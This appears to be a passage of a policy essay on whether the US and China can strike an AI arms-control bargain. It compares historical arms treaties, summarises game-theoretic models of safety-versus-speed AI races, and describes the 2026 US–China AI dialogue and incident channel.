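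China's government gives that ratio as its reason for staying out of arms talks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. On February 5, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian told a press conference that China's nuclear strength was not on the same level as that of the United States and Russia, so China would not join disarmament talks "for the time-being". American officials wanted any new treaty to cover China's growing stockpile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, the American official Thomas DiNanno also suggested that the United States could enlarge its own arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador responded by repeating the refusal.

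China has always attached a condition to its refusal. Its government argued in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), that the states with the largest arsenals should first make drastic, verifiable and irreversible cuts, and that all nuclear states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". On 16 October 2026 another spokesperson, Mao Ning, told reporters that asking China to join at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible (China News Service, 2026).

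Five weeks later the position softened slightly. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set out no steps toward limits, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out the usual demand that the others cut first. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the next day that there was still no basis for formal two- or three-country disarmament talks.

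According to Trump, the Chinese also say they will stop building weapons if the United States gives up 2,000. On SIPRI's figures, that would leave the United States with about 2,000, still more than three times China's present number. If his account is accurate, China is willing to accept a limit while still well behind. Trump called such a cut "a hard thing to do for me", though he also thought a country needs only about ten weapons.

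China is still expanding its arsenal. In *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, Liang (2026) contrasts China's claim that it keeps only the minimum it needs with American intelligence that missiles already fill a third of the silos at its new bases. SIPRI thinks China could have as many intercontinental missiles as either Russia or the United States by the turn of the decade. But even 1,000 warheads by 2030 would be only a quarter of either country's stockpile, so China could keep using its present argument for years.

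Other motives could also explain China's behavior. China held an earlier round of nuclear talks in November 2023, then dropped the talks in protest at American arms transfers to Taiwan. Feng (2026) argues in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to withdraw from it, to win concessions on other matters. A small arsenal also depends more on secrecy, because an enemy that knew where every missile was might hope to destroy them all. In its white paper, China accordingly treats openness about intentions as more useful than openness about numbers. It also objects strongly to American missile defenses, which threaten a small force more than a large one.

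China does accept some limits while it is behind. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, although the United States had run many more tests and learned more from them. Neither country has ratified the treaty, and the United States now accuses China of testing again. By the end of 2024, China had also received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 at civilian industrial sites. Both treaties ban the same things for all members, whereas a warhead ceiling would either leave China with fewer weapons than its rivals or require them to make large cuts.

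China's stated reason for refusing nuclear limits is that the American arsenal is much larger than its own. That reason hardly applies to AI if Beijing compares models, where the gap is narrow. But the United States has about seven times as much installed compute, almost the same ratio as in warheads, so Chinese negotiators could demand that it cut first if they compare chips.

### An offer to stop building battleships

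The best precedent for a leading state offering to stop is the American proposal at the Washington naval conference. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the main naval powers build no battleships or battlecruisers for ten years. He then listed the ships that each of the three largest navies should scrap or cancel, starting with the US Navy.

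| | Tonnage Hughes proposed to scrap or cancel | Ceiling in the treaty of February 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 583,375 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 448,928 | 315,000 |

Britain still had the largest fleet in service, but the United States was building fifteen large warships that, once finished, would have given it the most powerful navy in the world. Hughes offered to cancel all fifteen, on which the government had already spent more than $330 million. The American position then was closer to its position in AI today than its position in 1945 was, because the United States now has a small lead in finished models and a large lead in the capacity to make more.

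Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and accepted 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it much harder for either to attack Japan. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap, and the Americans and British kept or built two more ships each to compensate. The American delegation knew how far it could push Japan because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions.

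Japan accepted second place because it expected to do worse in a naval race. Its navy was already taking close to a third of the national budget, and the United States could outspend it for as long as Congress wished. Stalin did not expect to do worse by racing in 1946. He was behind, but he thought the Soviet Union could build its own bomb, and a state needs only a modest number of atomic bombs to get most of their value.

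Money is also the main alternative explanation to the balance of power. Britain was deep in war debt, and Congress had grown reluctant to pay for the ships Hughes was giving up, so he may have traded away a lead he could not have kept. But neither rival could be sure Congress would stop funding them, so the unfinished hulls still gave him some bargaining power.

The treaty held until Japan gave notice in 1934 and left at the end of 1936. Japanese naval officers had resented the ratio from the start, and by then their faction had prevailed at home. Fourteen years is a fairly long time for an arms treaty to last, but a state that is behind may sign unequal terms and come to hate them. Vinson had this treaty in mind when he told Truman's cabinet in 1945 that the United States had scrapped its ships and gone to sleep. However, Congress had chosen for years to keep the navy below the strength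 the treaty allowed.

Equality did not make the next negotiation easier, since two equal powers with different needs can disagree about how to measure parity. At Geneva in 1927, the United States and Britain accepted parity in cruisers in principle but could not agree on what it meant. Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its trade routes, and the Americans wanted fewer, heavier ones that could cross the Pacific. They did not settle the matter until 1930.

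### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

The Soviet Union rejected limits on long-range missiles when it was far behind the United States and agreed to them after it had roughly caught up. In January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of both countries' strategic nuclear missiles and bombers. The United States then had about four times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, which refused. By November 1969, when the SALT talks opened, the Soviet Union had about as many land-based missiles as the United States. The talks led to two agreements, which the two governments signed in May 1972.

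This is the cleanest comparison available because the countries and the weapons were the same, though other things changed between 1964 and 1972. In 1964 Washington had asked for verification inside the Soviet Union, and Nikita Khrushchev was still in power. By 1972 both sides had satellites that could count missile silos, so neither had to admit inspectors. Better satellites may have done as much as parity to make a deal possible.

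The ABM Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defense sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Both governments had come to think that an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. Each therefore gave up a system that would probably have provoked the other into building more missiles without providing much protection. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

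The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 on land and up to 950 on submarines, and the United States 1,054 on land and 710 on submarines. The Americans accepted lower limits because they had more bombers, which the agreement left out, and more than twice as many warheads. Neither government was giving up much, since the United States had no plans to build more launchers during those five years.

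Rough equality therefore meant that each side had a different advantage and the two more or less balanced. A US–China deal might look similar, with Chinese strength in one area offsetting American strength in chips. But such deals are hard to defend at home. Senator Henry Jackson objected to the higher Soviet numbers, and Congress asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with inferior levels. Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the same ceiling for both sides when they met at Vladivostok in 1974.

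### The lead in multiple warheads

The United States had a clear lead in one technology during the SALT talks, the MIRV, and the negotiators left it out of the agreement. A MIRV is a missile that carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. The United States first tested one in August 1968, and the Soviet Union was about five years behind.

In April 1970 the United States, which had been testing MIRVs for twenty months, proposed banning their testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. This would have stopped the Soviets from testing their own. The Soviets refused inspections and proposed banning production and deployment but not tests, which would have let them catch up while the Americans could not use what they had developed. Each side proposed the ban that suited its position in the race. In June 1970 the United States began deploying MIRVs on its Minuteman III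 missiles.

The American lead in MIRVs ended about when expected. The Soviets tested their own in 1973 and deployed them around 1975. Their largest missile could carry ten warheads, while the American Minuteman III carried three. By the end of the decade, American officials feared that a single Soviet attack could destroy most American land-based missiles. Kissinger, who had been Richard Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had MIRVs.

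This case is the strongest historical support for making an offer early. For five years the leader's restraint would have benefited the follower, but the leader used that time to deploy the weapon and ended up worse off than it would have been under a ban. A mutual halt already had broad support in the Senate, which urged one by 72 votes to 6 in April 1970.

Moscow might still have rejected a better offer. Satellites could count missiles but not the warheads inside them, and only flight tests revealed that a country was working on MIRVs. Once a country had tested enough to trust the design, a ban became almost impossible to verify. The Pentagon also wanted MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. The ABM Treaty removed most of that reason by limiting those defenses, but it came too late, two years after MIRV deployment had begun.

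### Two rivals and everyone else

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limited other countries far more than it limited its two main sponsors. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspection of their civilian nuclear programs in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

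The United States still had more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union in 1968, but the gap was closing quickly and either could devastate the other. They negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the Vietnam War was going on. The main obstacle was West Germany's possible role in a shared NATO nuclear force, which Washington had considered. Moscow would not sign a treaty that allowed it. The Americans dropped the plan in late 1966, and the two governments submitted identical drafts in August 1967.

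The leader gave up a scheme for its allies and got the follower's help in return. Both wanted the result for reasons that had little to do with which of them was ahead. President John Kennedy had warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have a bomb by the 1970s, and China tested one in 1964. SIPRI counts nine nuclear-armed states today. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because many governments had little wish for a bomb or relied on an ally's.

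The weak point of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is its sponsors' own promise to pursue disarmament. In May 2026, the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row, and SIPRI's director Karim Haggag called this another blow to the treaty's central bargain. China regarded the treaty as discriminatory for more than two decades and joined only in 1992. If Washington and Beijing agreed to keep dangerous AI away from others while developing it themselves, other governments would probably call that discriminatory too.

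### What eight cases can support

| Case | Balance | Result | Main explanation other than the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | United States able to outbuild the others | Agreement | Cost |
| Cruisers, 1927 | United States and Britain level | No agreement | Different naval needs |
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Soviet Union far behind | No agreement | Mistrust and fear of intimidation |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Soviet Union far behind | No agreement | Verification |
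| Non-proliferation, 1968 | Nearly level | Agreement | Shared fear of other countries |
| MIRVs, 1970 | United States about five years ahead | No agreement | Verification |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Roughly level | Agreement | Satellites; futility of defenses |
| Chinese warheads, 2026 | China far behind | No limits so far | Taiwan; secrecy; bargaining tactics |

Level powers reached agreement in two cases out of three, and unequal powers in one out of five. This is weak evidence that parity helps, because if the three agreements had fallen at random among the eight cases, level powers would have got at least two of them about 29 percent of the time. The result also depends on which powers are classed as level. If the United States is counted as still ahead in 1968, the figures become one in two for level powers and two in six for unequal ones, a difference too small to suggest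 a pattern.

How a follower expects the gap to change seems to matter more than the size of the gap on the day of the offer. The followers that refused limits expected to catch up, and the terms would have kept them behind. The Soviet Union refused such terms in 1946, in 1964 and over MIRV tests, and China refuses them now. Japan accepted such terms because it expected to fall further behind without them. The Soviet Union was well behind in missiles when it agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but it could go on testing underground.

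On this evidence, a bargain is still feasible at near-parity, but a freeze that would hold China a few months behind when its officials expect to catch up is not. Those who want to widen the American lead before negotiating can cite 1922, but they would have to persuade Beijing, as Hughes persuaded Tokyo, that it cannot win the race. A wide lead alone did not persuade Stalin or Khrushchev, and it has not yet persuaded Xi about warheads.

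Eight cases leave a lot unsettled. The United States took part in all of them and the Soviet Union in five, so the results may reflect those two governments more than leaders and followers in general. People also remember negotiations that took place but forget offers that officials never made because they expected a refusal. The result can also change while the balance stays the same. Washington and Moscow failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s but succeeded in 1987, after the Americans asked for less inspection.

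When the United States and the Soviet Union were level in 1972, each could already destroy the other, so a few hundred extra missiles made little difference and both could safely stop adding them. AI may have no point beyond which further gains matter so little. SALT I may have succeeded because both sides had enough, in which case it tells us little about two countries that are level and both want much more.

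### Where AI differs from ships and missiles

In 1922 governments agreed to scrap warships they owned, but most frontier AI models belong to American and Chinese companies, which can lobby against limits or move work abroad. American shipbuilders also lobbied against naval limits, paying William Shearer to attend the Geneva conference of 1927, where he worked against an agreement. China has allowed hundreds of chemical inspections at civilian sites, which shows that its government will open industry to foreigners under some conditions. But an inspector at an AI company would be close to its most valuable secrets, while a chemical inspector takes samples at a plant whose products are mostly well known.

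A model's trained parameters are also easy to copy. When the United States broke up a half-built battleship, anyone could see that it was gone, and replacing it would have taken years. A company could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few drives. Gromyko's demand that states destroy their existing stocks would therefore be nearly meaningless in AI, and an agreement would have to focus on future training or on the chips that run the models. The problem is worse for a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its inspectors can monitor reactors and enrichment plants, but nobody can put safeguards on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

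Negotiators would also find AI capabilities hard to count. SALT I counted launchers because satellites could see them, but MIRVs then multiplied the warheads on each one. Data centers are like launchers in being visible and roughly countable, and better algorithms are like MIRVs in getting more from the same hardware. Algorithms may do so much faster, however. Replacing single-warhead missiles with the three-warhead Minuteman III took the United States years. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as MIRI's treaty drafters assume, it would fall by a factor of 243 over the five years that SALT I was meant to last. Both countries could keep to an agreed number of chips and still build systems that neither had meant to allow.

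## Whether a close race makes each side take more risk

How much Washington and Beijing would gain from a bargain depends on what they would do without one. If two nearly level governments would skip safety work to get ahead, an agreement to slow down protects both from a danger that a country with a four-year lead could avoid on its own. Economists and political scientists have used formal models to study when rivals behave this way. These researchers mostly agree that a close race can be dangerous, but not that it is always more dangerous than a race with a clear leader.

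### Caution that costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

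Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap, Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the follower gets s(1 − e) on average. The follower could win instead by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. It has no reason to do so as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or more simply s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / e, or complete safety if the gap Δ is at least as large as the enmity e. This is the most caution it can take without tempting the follower to overtake, and taking less would add risk without any benefit.

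Suppose a leader has a capability of 0.8, a follower has 0.5, and enmity is 0.6. The gap of 0.3 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent chance that its AI causes a disaster. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. To match the leader's score, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which is also worth 0.2, so it would gain nothing. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to about 0.17 and the chance of disaster rises to 83 percent. If the gap grows to 0.6, the leader can choose complete safety.

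Teams may not know the gap, however. Armstrong and colleagues draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and compare three cases. With n teams, the winner's safety, which can never exceed 1, is

- µ / (en) if no team knows any capability, including its own
- c / (en − e + 1) if each team knows only its own
- Δ / e if every team knows them all, where Δ is the gap between the top two

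A higher µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. The table shows the average chance of disaster calculated from these formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |
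| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 percent | 42 percent |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous, and it becomes safer when skill matters more. However, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race slightly safer, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Depending on the other conditions, it is most dangerous either when they know everyone's capability or when they know only their own.

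These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, two teams that know they are exactly level take no precautions at all, which is hard to believe of any real developer. This result depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference.

### When luck helps decide the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. Two states face the same choice between safety and speed, but a higher score only makes victory more likely:

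chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score)))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. When m is low, a state that is behind can still win by luck, and as m grows, the model approaches the earlier one. Solving the equations for an enmity of 0.9, with each state knowing the other's capability, gives these results.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Risk of disaster if the states are level | Risk if one leads by 0.3 |
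|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 percent | 0 | 3 percent |
| 5 | 62 percent | 56 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 | 73 percent | 78 percent | 68 percent |
| No luck at all | 100 percent | 100 percent | 67 percent |

Being level is clearly more dangerous in a decisive race, but slightly safer in the least decisive race in the table. There, level states gain too little from cutting corners to bother, while a state that is behind still cuts a few to catch up. Decisiveness changes the risk far more than the gap does, so a six-month gap between the United States and China is alarming mainly to people who expect a small lead to settle the contest. The Chinese experts Mazarr describes, who expect a gradual contest, would put m much lower.

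Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rises as a technology matures, and use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily to speed up the work, and later carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, rivals will become less careful as they get closer to building the most dangerous systems.

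### Followers who are behind but still in the race

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, uses a comparison with runners to explain why a close race can be safer than one with a gap. Two runners who are neck and neck may not dare to cheat, and a runner far behind near the end may give up. The runner most likely to cheat is the one who is a little too far behind to win honestly.

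In their model, two states learn about a technology in three steps and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. At the third step, the technology is perfectly safe. A follower at the first step has only a crude version, which is risky to deploy because the follower barely understands it. If the follower catches up to the second step, it can deploy something as powerful as the crude version with much less risk.

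The result depends mainly on enmity multiplied by the chance that the crude version ends the race in a given period. If that product is no more than twice the risk of disaster from a well-understood version, both states wait, so there is no risk, whatever the gap. For example, if a well-understood version has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and the crude one has a 12 percent chance of ending the race, both states wait as long as enmity is below about 0.17. If the product is somewhat higher, the follower waits until it has caught up, so a level race is riskier. If it is higher still, the follower gambles while it is behind, so a race with a gap is riskier. These thresholds hold only for certain rates of progress and levels of risk, though Stafford and colleagues got similar results when they added more competitors or removed the perfectly safe third step.

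China looks like a capable follower, and its relations with the United States are hostile enough that this argument deserves attention. It counts against trying to widen the American lead by a few months, which could leave China frustrated but still able to take risks. A much wider lead might make China give up. The model has only three steps, though, so we cannot use it to determine whether a six-month gap counts as being behind or level.

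Stafford and colleagues also show that making a technology safer can backfire. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead if the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If safety research lowers that chance below about 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage, and the total risk rises. A leader that shared partial safety findings with its rival as a goodwill gesture could therefore increase the risk. Further safety improvements reduce the total risk. Backfiring is also less likely between bitter enemies, who would deploy anyway.

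Experimental evidence on how the trailing side behaves is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people raced in pairs, choosing in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more but increased a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Contrary to the preregistered hypothesis, raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not change how often people chose unsafe moves. An exploratory analysis found that the odds of an unsafe move nearly doubled after an opponent had made one. People also took more risks when they were behind, but this effect was less robust. People playing for small sums may behave differently from governments.

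### Two superpowers deciding whether to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of model to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work completely safe. A state that pauses can still win later, so the model describes slow, careful development more than a permanent halt. The most important variable is how bad governments think a catastrophe would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.

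The next table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race in which both states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Each cell gives the range of perceived costs that leads to that outcome.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Both race | Unsettled | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (level) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause | Above 8.9 |
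| 73 percent | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: both race or both pause | Above 4.3 |
| 88 percent | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses, the follower races | Above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues write that racing dominates near parity, but their formulas give more mixed results. A joint pause becomes possible with less perceived harm from racing when the states are level than at any other gap, because neither is desperate to catch up. But over a very wide range of perceived harm, a pause between level states depends on trust, since each would race if it expected the other to. When one state is far ahead, the follower is harder to persuade, but once it is persuaded, the pause needs little trust because the leader would pause anyway.

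*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the prospect of coming second makes waiting worth too little. The two models differ on whether fear can restrain a race at all, so neither is strong evidence on its own.

### What changes when an assumption fails

These models mostly assume that one side wins and the contest then ends. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that this may be wrong if several countries reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if spies and independent discovery prevent any of them from monopolizing it. Both are more likely when the gap is small. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the perceived cost at which states could pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8 if the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning. So although near-parity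 is dangerous because each side fears losing everything, it may also weaken that fear.

If a race can have more than one winner, more than one country can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take less care when the loser's precautions matter too, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. When the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its capability, each chooses a safety level only 55 percent as high as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. Whether the loser can still cause a disaster makes an even bigger difference in Gan's model. A two-year joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's program. If the other country continues its program after that, the chance is 79 percent, about the same as the 80 percent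 for an all-out race.

A race may also have no finish line. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that earn money continuously from their technology and can stop improving it at any time, and suggests that the model may also apply to the United States and China. Improving the technology risks a disaster that would end all income for both. Each company continues as long as another year's progress would raise its income by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of disaster. If that risk is 4 percent, a company continues when progress would add 10 percent to its income, but prefers to stop when it would add only 3 percent, provided its rival stops too. If there is no prize for being first and each company can see at once when the other stops, both stop by the time the percentage gain falls to the level of the risk. They still go further than a single company might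 have alone.

Treating each country as one decision-maker ignores the competition among its own companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raised the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent when no team knew its own capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding, that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources toward speed. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would do little to reduce this risk unless each government also restrained competition at home. But coordination at home is not enough either. In Gan's scenario, American companies that coordinated and had no foreign rival would devote 0.06 percent of their computing to making AI more capable, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed that policy while a foreign rival kept racing, they would lose the lead in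 about 14 months. Some domestic safety rules raise the worldwide risk in his scenario from 80 percent to as much as 97 percent, because they slow the leader late in the race and let a less careful follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

Finally, both governments have to believe that carelessness is dangerous. Suppose two evenly matched states face the values in the first row of the table, except that the worried state rates the harm from a catastrophe at 5 and the skeptical state rates it at 1. The skeptical state races whatever the other does. The worried state would have joined a pause, but it would pause alone only if it rated the harm above 8.9, so it races too. One skeptical government is therefore enough to make both race. If the worried state were well ahead, with an 88 percent chance of winning, it would pause even if the other raced. The skeptical government could be the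 American one, since Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax.

Extreme fear of racing can also make an agreement unenforceable. In Gan's model, an agreement depends on each government's threat to start racing again if the other cheats. When racing has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than carry out that threat, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the agreement can then last only until the eleventh month.

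### What publishing the gap would do

American and British government institutes already publish estimates of how far Chinese models trail. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, such information makes rivals compete less if it shows they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if it shows they are close. On average, public knowledge is safer than each side knowing only its own capability, unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition when m, the measure of decisiveness, passes about 6. At m = 6, a state with a score 0.1 higher has about a 65 percent chance of winning.

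Emery-Xu and colleagues support this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. By 1961, US officials knew that the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the American buildup on the earlier overestimate, but the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so accurate information did not end the race. When the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months.

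Most estimates put the AI gap at months, and that matters more here than the average over all possible gaps. If the race is decisive, publishing that figure is likely to make both sides less careful. Officials who want to go faster can also quote the smallest estimate. Keeping the estimates secret would not solve this, because anyone can test released models. Joint testing would at least make it harder for either side to act on a false alarm.

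Knowing whether a rival has slowed down is more useful than knowing how its models rank. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if news of a stop travels too slowly, neither company may ever stop, because the first to stop gets no quick response from the other. If the news travels fast enough, both always stop eventually. But when each suspects that the other might never stop, somewhat faster news can briefly make things worse, since each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. If they trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes. Governments could therefore put less effort into ranking each other's models and more into checking whether large training runs have stopped.

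### Urgency and feasibility

In the models, a small gap does not always make a bargain more urgent but less feasible. If governments come to see a catastrophe as more harmful, a bargain becomes more urgent and, up to a point, more feasible. In Roussel and colleagues' model, evenly matched states can only race if they put the harm from a catastrophe at 1, but could agree to pause if they put it at 2. If governments fear a catastrophe less, they lose both the motive for an agreement and the means of sustaining one.

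When a small lead can decide the race, evenly matched rivals take the most risk and have the most to gain from an agreement, but each also gains the most by cheating. That incentive to cheat shortens the pause they can sustain. In Gan's results, if a country that cheats would need a 12-month lead to win, a pause between equals can last about 12 months, compared with 19 months in his main example, where one country is six months behind.

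A leader's offer of technology in return for restraint may work best when the gap is moderate. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), another preliminary draft, models a leader that shares some of its discoveries if the follower gives up the most dangerous research. When the stakes are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A follower far behind poses too little threat to get a deal, and one that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to accept a deal. Sharing knowledge works in some cases where paying the follower does not, because a leader that has pulled far enough ahead can stop paying, whereas shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. On this account, a leader's offer might have better prospects with a gap of several months than it did under the American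 atomic monopoly, but might not work at all with a gap of a few weeks.

In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues, lower enmity usually reduces the danger and never increases it, whatever the gap. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier. A believable promise that the loser would keep its independence and share in the benefits could therefore make both countries more careful, even if they never agreed to slow down.

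## What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, when Chinese models were, by most estimates, between a few weeks and eight months behind American ones. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The two AI commitments that both governments have put in writing, a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, do not limit what either country may build, and neither do the few others that American officials have described.

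### From the Beijing summit to the first talks

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, the two presidents agreed there to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. They also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes this relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity".

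The two governments meant different things by stability. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares their official summaries of the meeting and concludes that Washington was promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. The Chinese government later treated AI talks as part of that doctrine. Xinhua reported that on 28 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, described communication with the United States on AI as part of building the new relationship, though he also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

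The two sides held a session four months later, during a round of trade talks in the United States. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, in the first such dialogue under Trump. On 24 September, Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the mechanism" for economic and trade consultations, the Securities Times reported in Chinese. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language.

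### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House then published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government published its own through Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists.

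| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |

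The substance is the same in both accounts, unlike that of the later commitments, but there is a minor difference in names. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's list uses "AI" throughout. In Xinhua's Chinese account of the November meeting, "super intelligence" appears only in the summary of what Trump said, and Xi speaks of AI. The two governments seem to disagree about whether they settled on a term, which is a reason to be careful about accepting either government's account of the other's promises.

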